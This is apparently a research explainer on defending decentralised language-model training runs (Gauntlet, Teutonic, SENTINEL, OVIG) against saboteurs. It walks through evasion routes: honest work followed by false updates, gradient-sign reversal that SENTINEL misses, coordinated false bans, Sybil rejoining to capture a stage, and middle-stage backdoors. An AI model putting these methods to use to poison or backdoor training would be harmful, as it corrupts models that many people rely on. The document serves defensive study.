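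The validator runs cheaper checks on a larger group. It makes sure that updates arrive on time and in the right format, and that contributors are working from the current model. For the last check, each contributor reports two values from every tensor (a block of parameters), and the validator calculates

SyncScore = (1 / αN) × Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(contributor)|

where N is the number of values and α the learning rate. In Templar-1B every parameter moved by α, up or down, in each round, so the score is a rough count of how many rounds behind a contributor is. Anyone above 3 fails. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, and five in a row cut it to 24 percent.

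The final score is

PeerScore = μ × LossRating

Rewards are proportional to the square of a contributor's lead over the lowest scorer. One account with a lead of 10 would earn ten times as much as ten accounts with a lead of 1 each, so contributors earn the most by putting all their hardware behind a single account. This incentive doesn't constrain an attacker who doesn't care about rewards.

Only the top scorers' updates enter the model, all with equal weight.

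### The Templar-1B run

Templar-1B ran for 20,000 rounds. The validator tested five contributors per round, and the run aggregated the updates of the top 15. The standard script processed about 400,000 tokens per contributor per round, but contributors could change the script, so Lidin and colleagues can only estimate the total, which they put at 100 to 200 billion tokens.

Templar-1B did about as well as a model trained conventionally on 120 billion tokens. Both scored 51.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Templar-1B scored 59.2 percent and the conventional model 58.9 percent. Templar-1B also learned faster in the first half of the run, which suggests that the payments got people to do extra work.

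Lidin and colleagues tested the rating system separately in a simulation with three contributors. One followed the standard procedure, one trained on twice as much text, and one paused for three rounds and continued from an outdated model. The ratings soon put them in the right order, but none was trying to do harm.

### How a false update could still get in

Lidin and colleagues name two remaining weaknesses. Some malicious behaviour may not show up in the scores. A single bad update may also get in before the validator has downgraded its sender, and they give the example of a pseudo-gradient so large that including it once would disrupt the aggregation.

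The delay arises because Gauntlet admits contributors based on their record. An attacker can do honest work until they reach the top 15 and then send a false update, which the validator may not test that round. Lidin and colleagues don't say how many contributors Templar-1B had. With 24, the validator would test each one about once every five rounds, and an attacker would have a 31 percent chance of going five rounds untested.

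Even a failed test may not remove the attacker at once. Lidin and colleagues expect very negative scores to push malicious contributors out quickly, but the rating uses only the order of the scores. An update that would wreck the model lowers its sender's rating no more than one that is slightly worse than the other four. The top 15 get the low-compute checks more often, but these don't test the update's quality. An attacker can pass them by keeping an accurate copy of the model and sending false updates in the correct format.

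Templar-1B therefore also limited the effect of any one update. Before averaging, the run scaled each of the 15 updates to a length of 1. It then kept only the sign of each entry in the average and moved every parameter by α in the corresponding direction.

Both measures are necessary. With signs alone, a contributor who sent an enormous vector could decide the direction of every parameter. Scaling prevents this by limiting each contributor's vector to a fixed length. Ignoring compression, suppose every honest entry has the same size *u*, and for some parameter nine honest contributors send +*u* and five send −*u*. The sum is +4*u*, so the attacker needs an entry beyond −4*u* to reverse it. An entry that large adds as much to the vector's squared length as 16 ordinary entries, so the attacker can reverse at most one in 16 such parameters. The attacker can easily decide the sign where honest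 contributors are evenly split, but the direction probably matters least there.

Signs also limit the damage if an attacker takes over a whole round. Roughly the worst they can do is reverse every step, and one honest round then returns the model to about where it was. The run loses two rounds out of 20,000, which is trivial.

An attacker who kept several places in the top 15 would be a bigger problem. Eight places could decide nearly every sign, and fewer might be enough because honest updates partly cancel one another. Lidin and colleagues say that scaling greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine contributors in practice, but they give no figures.

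The scores are more likely to miss a backdoor than an attempt at derailment, because an update that adds a hidden behaviour can also lower the loss and earn a reward. *Ghost in the Cloud* reports experiments in which a single malicious participant significantly weakened a language model's safety training. A saboteur trying to derail the run might still find an update that helps in the validator's small test step but does harm in the larger combined step, though nobody seems to have tried this against Gauntlet.

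### Relying on the validator

Gauntlet relies on a trusted validator, whereas BTARD was designed to work without a trusted party. Because the validator tests updates on its own text, Gauntlet does not require attackers to make up less than half of the participants.

Bittensor tries to keep validators honest by making them stake tokens, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty work. It also combines the reward scores of several validators. But in Templar-1B, only the validator with the largest stake published the list of the top 15 and kept the checkpoints. Contributors who ignored its list would fail the synchronisation check, because their models would drift away from the validator's.

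An attacker could therefore target the validator instead of trying to get past Gauntlet, either by hacking it or by buying a larger stake and taking over its role. While the validator is working, its operator can respond to an attack by removing the sender or going back to a checkpoint. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could decentralise these jobs too.

Covenant AI, the company behind both runs, published a progress report called *Checkpoint-One* partway through Covenant-72B. It describes a similar arrangement, in which the validator with the largest stake, or the most trustworthy one, kept the checkpoints. The model was so big that the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave contributors out of sync. All updates also passed through cloud storage, so an outage there could have stopped everyone. Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, lists the subnet's model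 storage and parts of its governance as still centralised.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B began on 12 September 2025 and used Gauntlet at 60 times the model size.

| | Templar-1B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 100 to 200 billion | about 1.1 trillion |
| Rounds | 20,000 | about 6,190 |
| Updates combined per round | 15 | at most 20, on average 16.9 |
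| Hardware per contributor | one H100 for the standard script | at least eight B200s |
| Limits on one update | scaling to length 1, then signs | scaling relative to the median length |

A round took 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so 6,190 rounds would take about three months without interruptions. The organisers watched the run and stepped in when necessary, so an attacker would have had to contend with them as well as with Gauntlet. At one point participation was lower than planned, so they held the contributors' learning rate steady for 13,500 local steps to allow for a longer run. When progress stalled later, they cut the learning rate for the combined update from 1 to 0.65.

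On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, according to an appendix to Lidin and colleagues' report on the run. The validator selected an average of 16.9 and turned away about three in ten. The report mentions failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying as reasons, but doesn't count them separately. Since 16.9 is well below the limit of 20, the validator probably often left places empty rather than fill them with weaker updates.

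At least 70 different accounts contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the number of participants, because accounts can change owners. But there could have been fewer than 70 participants, because one owner can hold several accounts.

In an average round, each account supplied about 6 percent of the combined update.

Covenant-72B used a different protection against large updates. It scaled the updates relative to their median length, so that an enormous one counted for no more than a typical one, and then took a plain average. If one of 17 contributors sends an honest update with its direction reversed, the combined step makes 15/17, or 88 percent, of its normal progress. With two such contributors, it makes 76 percent. The run would take longer and cost more, but it would still converge.

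The published method no longer includes the sign step, and this may matter against a cleverer attack. Scaling limits an update's total length but not how an attacker distributes that length across parameters. In the attack on Krum by El Mhamdi and colleagues, the attacker puts nearly all the error into one parameter. The sign step in Templar-1B would have limited that parameter to moving by α per round, but in Covenant-72B it might have moved much further. The compression format may have prevented this, because contributors had to send 64 values from every block of 4,096, each rounded to two bits, which limits how far an attacker can concentrate an update. Lidin and colleagues don't examine whether it did.

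### How good the finished model was

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the seven tests in the report. MMLU covers school and university subjects, and ARC-Challenge is a harder set of science questions. Other companies trained K2 and LLaMA-2-70B in ordinary data centres.

| Model | Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | permissionless | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
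| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) | whitelisted | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience (40 billion) | whitelisted | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| K2 (65 billion) | data centre | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | data centre | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as the two data-centre models, though LLaMA-2-70B trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from the last phase of its run, which used about 14 billion tokens of better material, including instructions, code and mathematics; before that phase it scored 62.5. Both data-centre models are old. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, wrote that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but it might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

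These results are good evidence that Gauntlet can get useful work out of paid strangers, some of whom will have looked for shortcuts, but weak evidence about sabotage. The report, including its appendices, doesn't describe a controlled attack. A run with no attackers would have finished too, and few people had a reason to attack this one, because the model was years behind the best and threatened neither public safety nor a competitor's business. A dangerous run, the kind Long wants outsiders to be able to stop, would attract more determined opponents.

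Researchers could test this, and attackers could rehearse it, without disturbing a live run. Covenant AI has published intermediate checkpoints, so anyone with enough hardware could restart from one, add false updates and measure the damage.

### Whitelisting as a defence

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience approved their contributors in advance, which makes Sybil attacks harder and bans more effective. Organisers who know each contributor's identity can also take a saboteur to court.

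Whitelisted runs are often small, though, so each contributor supplies a large share of the updates. INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 contributors at a time, so a single one who turned malicious would have supplied at least 7 percent. That is enough to ruin a run that uses plain averaging with no other checks.

Whitelisted runs can also be fairly open. Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute computing power to INTELLECT-1 through its platform when the run launched. The protection then depends on who controls the software on the donated machines. A contributor can falsify an update if they run the training program on their own computer, but not if they only pay for hardware that the organisers run.

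The benchmark results are weak evidence about whether whitelisting works, because the models also differed in size, data and methods. Both whitelisted models were smaller than Covenant-72B and did worse, and Consilience's MMLU score was no better than guessing among four answers. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the Consilience run mainly as proof that a model of that size could be trained over the internet.

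Whitelisting also has drawbacks. It keeps out hardware whose owners the organisers don't know, and whoever controls admissions is a weak point. Covenant-72B's validator was a weak point too, so in this respect that run gained less from open entry than one might expect.

### The record of real attacks

No one has documented sabotage of an open training run. In its progress report, Covenant AI lists validator crashes and contributors who fell out of sync or missed the time window, and says the loss had shown few spikes. Snewin writes that Node-0, an open run that split its model by layers, never needed a rollback, even though its checks on contributors were weak.

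Someone may have tried an attack even though none has been reported. A weak attack would look like noise or a faulty machine, and a company whose tokens trade on a market has little reason to disclose one.

The organisers worried more about people gaming the rewards. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, Subnet 3 held optimisation contests after Covenant-72B and normally paid out only about 5 percent of the contributors' rewards. It burned (destroyed) the remaining tokens, and burned all of the rewards if it detected an exploit.

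### After Covenant AI left Bittensor

The most serious disruption on record came from a quarrel between organisers. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly controlling the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare said that Steeves had cut off payments to the company's subnets, shut down its infrastructure, removed its control over its own discussion channels and sold tokens to pressure it. Dare and Steeves had co-written the Gauntlet paper.

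Steeves denied this the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said that he had no power to suspend payments and that his sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts. He didn't answer the claim that he controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades.

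Bittensor's main token fell by 15 percent within two hours of the announcement, from $338 to $285. If a successful derailment attack had a similar effect, the attacker could recover some of the attack's cost by betting against the token beforehand.

Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere, and OpenAgents' *OAPN #3* reports that some people connected with Templar moved to the OpenAgents network. Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 within days under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) quotes his plan to train a trillion-parameter model and his warning not to buy the subnet's token yet, because Dare still held the owner key.

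The first major model, Teutonic-I, was much smaller, with 8.6 billion parameters. It came out of a competition that Teutonic says ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. It averaged 62.3 percent on 11 tests, compared with 57.6 percent for Covenant-72B. But contributors could train on any data they liked, and Teutonic doesn't say in its description whether anyone checked that data for test questions. Teutonic has also published the untrained starting point for a 110-billion-parameter successor.

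Teutonic no longer merges updates. Each contributor takes the current best model, trains it privately and submits the result as a challenger. The validator uses a blockchain number that depends on the submission to select text, then runs both models on it. It resamples the results 10,000 times to estimate the average improvement in loss. The challenger wins only if the lower bound of that estimate, at a significance level of 0.001, is above 0.0015.

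The validator tests every change before accepting it, which removes the delay that worried Gauntlet's designers. A model spoiled by false gradients would fail that test. A saboteur could still try to keep the validator busy with worthless challengers, attack the validator itself or submit a better model with a hidden behaviour.

The method wastes a lot of work, however. Only 203 of the 2,163 challengers won, and the competition discarded the other 91 percent. Contributors also can't combine their computing power on the same step, even though combining it is the main reason for sharing a run.

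## Runs that split the model by layers: Node-0 and SENTINEL

Covenant-72B and Teutonic need contributors who can hold a complete model. In a pipeline, each contributor holds only one stage (a group of consecutive layers), so people with gaming hardware can join. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a blockchain project that replaced a contest between owners of complete models with one shared pipeline.

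Robust averaging rules like Krum can protect the parameter gradients that contributors at the same stage average together, but not the signals that pass between stages, because nobody averages those. These signals are the activations on the forward pass and the activation gradients on the backward pass. (An activation gradient measures how the loss would change if the previous stage's activations changed.) Each batch travels separately, and the activations for a page of tax law should differ from those for a recipe, so their median would be useless to the next stage.

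A false signal also corrupts the output of honest stages later in the chain, so a checker may flag the wrong contributor. Suppose an attacker at the second stage adds an error of 0.1, each later stage increases the error by half, and the checker flags any stage whose output error exceeds 0.2. The error is 0.15 after the third stage and 0.225 after the fourth, so the checker flags the fourth contributor, who is honest.

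### An attack from the middle of the chain

In *Position*, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested how much harm one bad stage can do. They took pretrained language models, split each across six machines and trained them further. In the forward attack, one machine reversed the sign of its activations. In the backward attack, it replaced its gradients with random numbers. The machine attacked with a probability of 30 or 70 percent. The table gives the perplexity of some of the resulting models (lower is better).

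| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 30% | Forward, 70% | Backward, 30% | Backward, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters, Wikipedia | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT, 350 million, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, scientific abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

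At 70 percent, the attacks usually destroyed abilities that the models had before the experiment began. At 30 percent, several attacked models ended up better than the unattacked ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had trained for so long that they were overfitting, or memorising their training text. This makes them a poor baseline, but a rise from 41 to 3,578 is large enough to show damage without a precise one.

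The rising loss would soon reveal such an attack. By contrast, *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker who controls a single middle stage can plant a backdoor while barely changing the loss.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose doing all the work twice. Each contributor keeps a copy of the previous contributor's layers, receives both the input and the output of that stage, and recalculates the output to see whether it matches. A dishonest contributor could send a false input with a matching output, so the contributor two stages back also sends the input directly.

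If the fifth contributor raises an alarm, the culprit could be the third, the fourth, or the fifth itself, raising a false alarm. A trusted central server relays every message, which rules out the third. For that step, the server skips the other two and passes the data straight from the third contributor to the sixth. Under the forward attack, the OPT model's perplexity on web pages was 34.9 with this defence and 3,564 without it.

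Lu and colleagues argue from logic that the method detects every attack, but they did not test detection separately. Their argument holds for a single attacker, the case they assume, but two neighbouring attackers could defeat the scheme. The first sends false activations. The second raises no alarm and processes them correctly, so everything the next contributor checks will match.

The larger drawback is the cost. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate that duplicating the work halves the speed of training.

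### Node-0

Pluralis, Long's company, ran an open pipeline on a much larger scale. According to Snewin, the Node-0 run trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens in a little over three weeks. It had 303 active participants and used more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips. The loss fell to 2.75 and kept pace with that of a comparison run on centralised hardware. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/300 of Covenant-72B's total.

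Its authorising server decided which machines could take part, and Snewin describes the checking as "a weak form of verification" that covered only the integrity of the code. Pluralis did not check the numbers that contributors sent, so little else would have stopped an attacker who got past the code check or altered the messages after the program had produced them. Snewin says that Pluralis should eventually add robust averaging and checks at each stage.

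In Node-0, programs called trainers carried each batch's activations from contributors at one stage to contributors at the next. The trainers ran on ordinary processors and gave more work to the contributors who returned it fastest. This could have helped a saboteur, because someone who made up activations instead of computing them would have returned them very quickly and probably been sent extra batches.

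Sabotage would also have been hard to distinguish from accidental failures. Connections failed so often that some contributors averaged their gradients with only a tenth of their peers, and their copies of the layers drifted apart. The model still converged, which is good evidence that a pipeline can survive a lot of accidental disorder, but the run did not test whether it can survive deliberately false activations.

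### How SENTINEL checks a signal

Pluralis published a defence, SENTINEL, in March 2026. Trusted verifier nodes between the stages check every message passing through, without recomputing it. Dolatabadi and colleagues considered rechecking a random sample of the work, as BTARD does, but some pipeline attacks ruin a model within a few steps, before a spot-check is likely to find them.

For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations, calculated like momentum but from the mean of all the stage's contributors. It keeps another for the activation gradients. In the main experiments, the old average had a weight of 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. An honest contributor's activations won't match the average, because each batch contains different text. But the distance between honest activations and the average stays fairly steady, so the verifier looks for unusual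 distances. It uses four measures:

- the mean absolute difference between the entries of the signal and those of the average;
- the mean squared difference after rescaling both to the same mean and spread;
- the fraction of entries whose sign differs from the average's;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both onto random directions and measures how far the values would have to move for the two distributions to match.

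If the running average is (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and an honest signal is (1.8, −0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the mean absolute difference is 0.35 and one of the four signs differs. If the contributor reverses the signal, the mean absolute difference rises to 1.65 and three signs differ.

The verifier sets its thresholds from recent honest distances, using the last 100 steps in the main experiments. It finds their median and quartiles, and flags a signal if

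|distance − median| ≥ k × (upper quartile − lower quartile)

With quartiles of 0.30 and 0.40, a median of 0.35 and the conventional k of 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.20 and 0.50. It therefore accepts the honest signal and rejects the reversed one. It also rejects signals that are too close to the average, so a contributor can't get through by copying the average. The verifier keeps adjusting k so that only a small fraction of past honest signals, typically under 1 percent, would fall outside the limits.

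Exceeding the limit on any of the four measures counts as a violation. Five violations lead to a ban, but 100 clean steps in a row remove one violation. A signal more than 100 times over the threshold leads to an immediate ban. An attacker could therefore stay in the run by cheating about once every 100 steps. The attacker would gain little if the verifier flagged the signal each time, because flagging also limits the damage.

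When a verifier flags a contributor's activations, it warns the verifiers at later stages, which leave that batch out of their averages and don't flag other contributors for odd results it causes. The batch still travels to the last stage, so the contributors don't notice anything. On the backward pass, the verifiers replace the batch's gradients with the stored running average. If the false signal is a gradient, they make the same replacement for every earlier stage it would have reached.

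If a verifier flags more than half of a stage's contributors at once, it treats this as a shift in the data and clears them all. An attacker who controlled a majority of the contributors at one stage would therefore be cleared too.

### What the tests found

In the main experiment, 128 simulated contributors trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model built like Meta's Llama 3. The model was split into 16 stages with eight contributors each. Attackers made up two of the eight at each stage open to them, and they became active a quarter at a time. The run lasted 5,000 steps, with no attacks in the first 1,000. The table gives the final loss on text from C4, a collection of web pages.

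| What the attackers sent | Loss, no defence | Loss, SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Activations: all zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations: random values | 7.78 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Activations: 100 steps out of date | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations: sign reversed | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients: all ones | 10.63 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients: noise modelled on *A Little Is Enough* | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
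| Gradients: sign reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

A model that treats all of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens as equally likely has a loss of 11.76, so the zeros wiped out everything the attacked model had learned. SENTINEL prevented nearly all the damage from the most destructive attacks, usually by banning each attacker within about seven steps.

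False activations often did more harm than false gradients of the same kind. The disguised noise, for example, raised the loss to 7.68 when the attackers put it in the activations. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that activations are far larger numbers than gradients, so an attacker can change them by more. They add that a false activation disturbs every later stage on the way forward and then all the stages on the way back, while a false gradient reaches only earlier stages.

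SENTINEL caught no attackers who flipped gradient signs on C4, and very few on the other two text collections. This is probably because activation gradients vary around zero from batch to batch, so a reversed gradient is about as far from the running average as the original. On all three collections, reversing every sign did less harm than flipping 1 percent of them. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't explain why.

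Another test combined the attacks. Three of the eight contributors at each stage attacked, each with a randomly chosen method, and all of them started at the same time. The loss on C4 was 3.83. SENTINEL caught 92 percent of the attackers, but 16 percent of the contributors it banned were honest. With 13 stages open to attack, that works out to 36 of 39 attackers caught and seven honest contributors banned.

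SENTINEL's results were more mixed on larger models. With 4 billion parameters and 176 contributors, it caught 69 percent of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In a test with 1.2 billion parameters, some attackers sent activations 100 steps out of date. SENTINEL banned all of them, along with five honest contributors for every three attackers. The run had the same ratio of honest contributors to attackers, so banning everyone would have scored just as well.

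Each mistaken ban helps a derailment attack by taking honest computing power out of the run, and attackers could cause more of these bans by coordinating. When three of eight contributors at each stage sent disguised noise in their activations, SENTINEL's detection kept working as long as no more than 60 percent of the attackers acted at the same time. Above that, it banned many more honest contributors. Someone who owned all the attacking machines could easily coordinate them.

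Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how SENTINEL worked, kept a matching running average and drifted slowly away from it. Without a defence, this attack raised the loss to 7.78, but SENTINEL detected every attacker. This is encouraging, but an attacker who had read the paper would probably flip gradient signs instead.

The most realistic test used 128 separate machines rented from Amazon, with 32 trainers also acting as verifiers. Training broke down without SENTINEL and continued with it, although a third of the attackers in the mixed test were never caught. A single undetected attacker can distort every trainer's running average, because the trainers route batches at random and so all eventually use the same contributors. The trainers may then ban all the honest contributors at that stage.

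### Do undetected attacks do little harm?

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that SENTINEL can afford to miss some attackers, because an attack weak enough to escape detection does little damage. They support this with a theorem. Leaving out constants that depend on the training settings, it limits the average squared gradient over T steps to

1/T + ζ² + σ²

where σ² measures ordinary noise and ζ is the largest error that undetected attackers can cause in a stage's parameter gradient:

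ζ = γGτ / (L(1 + γ))

Here γ is the attackers' share of the stage, τ is the detection threshold, and L is the fastest rate at which the distance measure can change with the signal. G is the most an error can grow as it passes through the later stages.

The first term disappears as training continues, but the other two remain, so attackers can leave a permanent error without stopping the run. "Little harm" therefore means that the model settles near a point where ordinary training could have stopped, and that a stricter threshold brings it closer.

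The size of that error depends heavily on G, which Dolatabadi and colleagues didn't measure. If each of 15 later stages could enlarge an error by 50%, G would include a factor of about 440, and the limit would be very loose. The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold and a simpler training method than the experiments used.

A more serious problem is that the proof shows only that a small enough change to a signal will escape detection. The theorem requires the reverse, that every change which escapes detection is small. Reversing a gradient changes it by twice its own length, yet SENTINEL missed the reversal every time in the main tests.

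The case for "little harm" therefore depends on the experiments. The worst undetected attack on C4, which flipped gradient signs, raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99. That increase is well beyond chance, since repeating two of the other attacks with five random seeds changed the loss by only about 0.01. Training the same model without attackers for 30,000 steps instead of 5,000 lowered its loss to 3.35. By rough interpolation, the model would have reached 3.99 without attackers in 40 to 50 percent fewer than 5,000 steps, so the attack may have wasted nearly half the run, although it didn't derail it.

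A 30,000-step test under attack gave better results, with a loss on C4 of 3.36, only 0.01 higher than without attackers. Half the contributors at each stage were malicious, but they began attacking one at a time, each with a randomly chosen method. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if they all flipped gradient signs for the whole run.

### A majority at every stage

SENTINEL requires attackers to make up less than half of every stage. This is harder to guarantee than an honest majority in the run as a whole, because the stages are small. In a run with 128 contributors, an attacker needs 64 places to make up half of the total but only four to make up half of one stage. One stage is enough, since every batch has to pass through it.

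Dolatabadi and colleagues work out how many attackers a run can tolerate if the organisers assign contributors to stages at random. With p stages, d contributors per stage and b attackers in total, every stage keeps its honest majority with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

b ≤ dp/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

The first term is half of all contributors, and the second is a safety margin for unlucky draws. For 16 stages and a failure chance of 5 percent, ln(p/ε) is ln 320, or about 5.77. With eight contributors per stage, as in the main experiment, the limit is

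64 − 16 × √(4 × 5.77) ≈ −12.9

A negative limit guarantees nothing, even if there is only one attacker. Larger stages do better.

| Contributors per stage | Contributors in total | Attackers allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | no guarantee | – |
| 12 | 192 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 320 | 38 | 12% |
| 50 | 800 | 207 | 26% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 528 | 33% |

The formula gives a conservative limit, and a direct calculation for eight contributors per stage gives a higher one. If the organisers place 12 attackers at random among 128 contributors, the chance that they fill at least half of some stage is about 4 percent. With 13 attackers, it is nearly 6 percent. The limit is therefore about 9 percent of contributors, far below the quarter in the main experiment. That experiment avoided the problem by placing exactly two attackers at each stage open to them. If 32 attackers had been placed at random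 among all 128 positions, the chance of their filling at least half of some stage would have been more than 80 percent.

Random assignment doesn't help much if attackers can try again. In a run with 16 stages, an attacker who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names will land at a chosen stage about once in 16 attempts, and can keep those accounts and abandon the rest. Some systems don't assign places at random. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that sends the most capable newcomers to whichever stage is slowing the run. This makes sense for speed, and the system is designed to survive crashes rather than attacks, but a saboteur with good hardware could predict which stage they would join.

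Small stages also weaken the older defences. SENTINEL doesn't check the averaging of parameter gradients among contributors at the same stage, so a run needs a robust rule for that step too. With eight contributors at a stage, Krum's proof covers two attackers and Bulyan's requirement allows only one. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested each rule alongside SENTINEL with three in eight contributors malicious, and the loss stayed below 3.9. But these attackers falsified only the signals between stages, so the test shows that the defences can work together without showing that they would stop someone who also falsified parameter gradients.

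### Whom the organisers have to trust

SENTINEL also needs honest participants to hold some layers. In the experiments, attackers could not hold the first layer or the last two. An attacker with the first layer could corrupt the text before any verifier saw it, and one with the last layer could calculate the loss from wrong answers and send plausible but false gradients to everyone else. This assumption isn't very demanding, because in Blagoev and colleagues' system the party that supplies the training data already holds both ends of the pipeline, where the data is needed.

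The honest warm-up is a bigger concession, because the verifiers have to learn what normal signals look like before outsiders arrive. When the warm-up was much shorter than 1,000 steps, they banned too many honest contributors. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that organisers begin with one complete pipeline of their own. In their example, the organisers run 40 machines, one for each layer, and later admit 280 from the public. The organisers then control one of the eight machines at each layer, so attackers would need four of the seven public machines to make up half of a layer. Keeping the first pipeline also lets the run continue if all the volunteers leave.

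Some of Pluralis's later runs relied on the organisers much more than that. A dashboard for its 8-billion-parameter run showed Pluralis supplying 92 percent of the computing power and outside contributors 8 percent. That split makes an honest majority easy to keep, but few outsiders are taking part.

Finally, SENTINEL depends on trusted verifiers. The organisers can afford to run these themselves. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that, at Amazon's prices, a trainer that doubles as a verifier costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a contributor's machine in a run with 4 billion parameters. They leave the problem of volunteer verifiers to future work, but it may soon become pressing. Pluralis' *Agora*, which describes the company's current training system, warns that a long run will eventually attract people who join to disrupt it. Yet Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that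 a test run in September 2026, with 13 billion parameters, replaced the central trainers with routing between peers. SENTINEL was designed to run on those trainers, and without them the organisers would need another trusted party to see every message.

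## Replaying the work and taking deposits: OVIG and related schemes

SENTINEL missed reversed gradients because it compared each signal with a running average instead of the correct answer for that batch. A validator can get the correct answer by repeating the computation. Repeating all of it would take as much hardware as the run itself, so most proposals repeat a random sample and use deposits to discourage cheating in the rest:

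1. The contributor locks up a deposit, does the work and saves the model's state at agreed points.
2. They publish a hash of the saved states, which they then can't alter unnoticed.
3. A random number that nobody could predict decides which parts to check.
4. A validator starts from one saved state, repeats the steps that follow and compares the result with the next saved state.
5. If the two don't match, the contributor loses the deposit.

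BTARD's random checks follow nearly the same order, and the penalty is a ban. Validators may get careless if they rarely find anything wrong, and Long mentions schemes that pay them "jackpots" for checking.

### Honest machines that disagree

The comparison in step 4 is hard because two honest machines rarely get exactly the same result. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order with 32-bit precision and rounding the sum to 16 bits gives 23.391. Swapping the last two gives 23.375.

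A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. Two machines with the same data, software and random seed can therefore diverge during training until their models make different predictions.

Srivastava and colleagues make the trainer's and validator's results identical. Both machines calculate with 64 bits and round to 32 after each operation, which removes most of the differences. When a value lies close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it rounded the value and the validator copies that choice. Three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical models this way. The largest model was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

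### Proof-of-Learning and its loose tolerance

The alternative is to accept small differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) did this in a scheme that lets someone who claims a model show that they trained it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. A verifier repeats some of the steps and accepts them if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the saved ones. To save time, the verifier checks only the largest updates, on the assumption that forgeries contain big jumps.

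In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) forged proofs with a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. Several of these researchers had helped design proof-of-learning. They showed that attackers who know how the verifier selects updates to check can steer it towards updates they choose. The tolerance is also a weakness, because it has to be wide enough to allow for the noise in honest training, and nobody has a precise model of how that noise builds up. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

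These forgeries don't translate directly into derailment attacks, because a forger has to reach one particular model, while any bad model will do for a saboteur. A loose tolerance still helps both attackers.

### How OVIG measures honest differences

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures the tolerance in advance on real hardware. The system is for a customer who pays one outside provider to post-train an existing model, meaning to train it further for a particular purpose. It wasn't designed for an open run with many contributors.

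The customer first publishes everything that determines the result, including the starting model, the data, the order of the batches and the random seeds. The provider saves the trained parameters every *s* steps, where *s* is the stride. The parameters saved at the end of each interval are also the start of the next, so the provider can't quietly resume from a different state. Once the provider has finished, a committee replays randomly chosen intervals.

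The committee then has two versions of the interval's endpoint, its own and the provider's. It computes a gradient at each on the same batch and subtracts one from the other. Su and colleagues compare gradients rather than weights because clipping and scaling can shrink an error before it reaches the weights.

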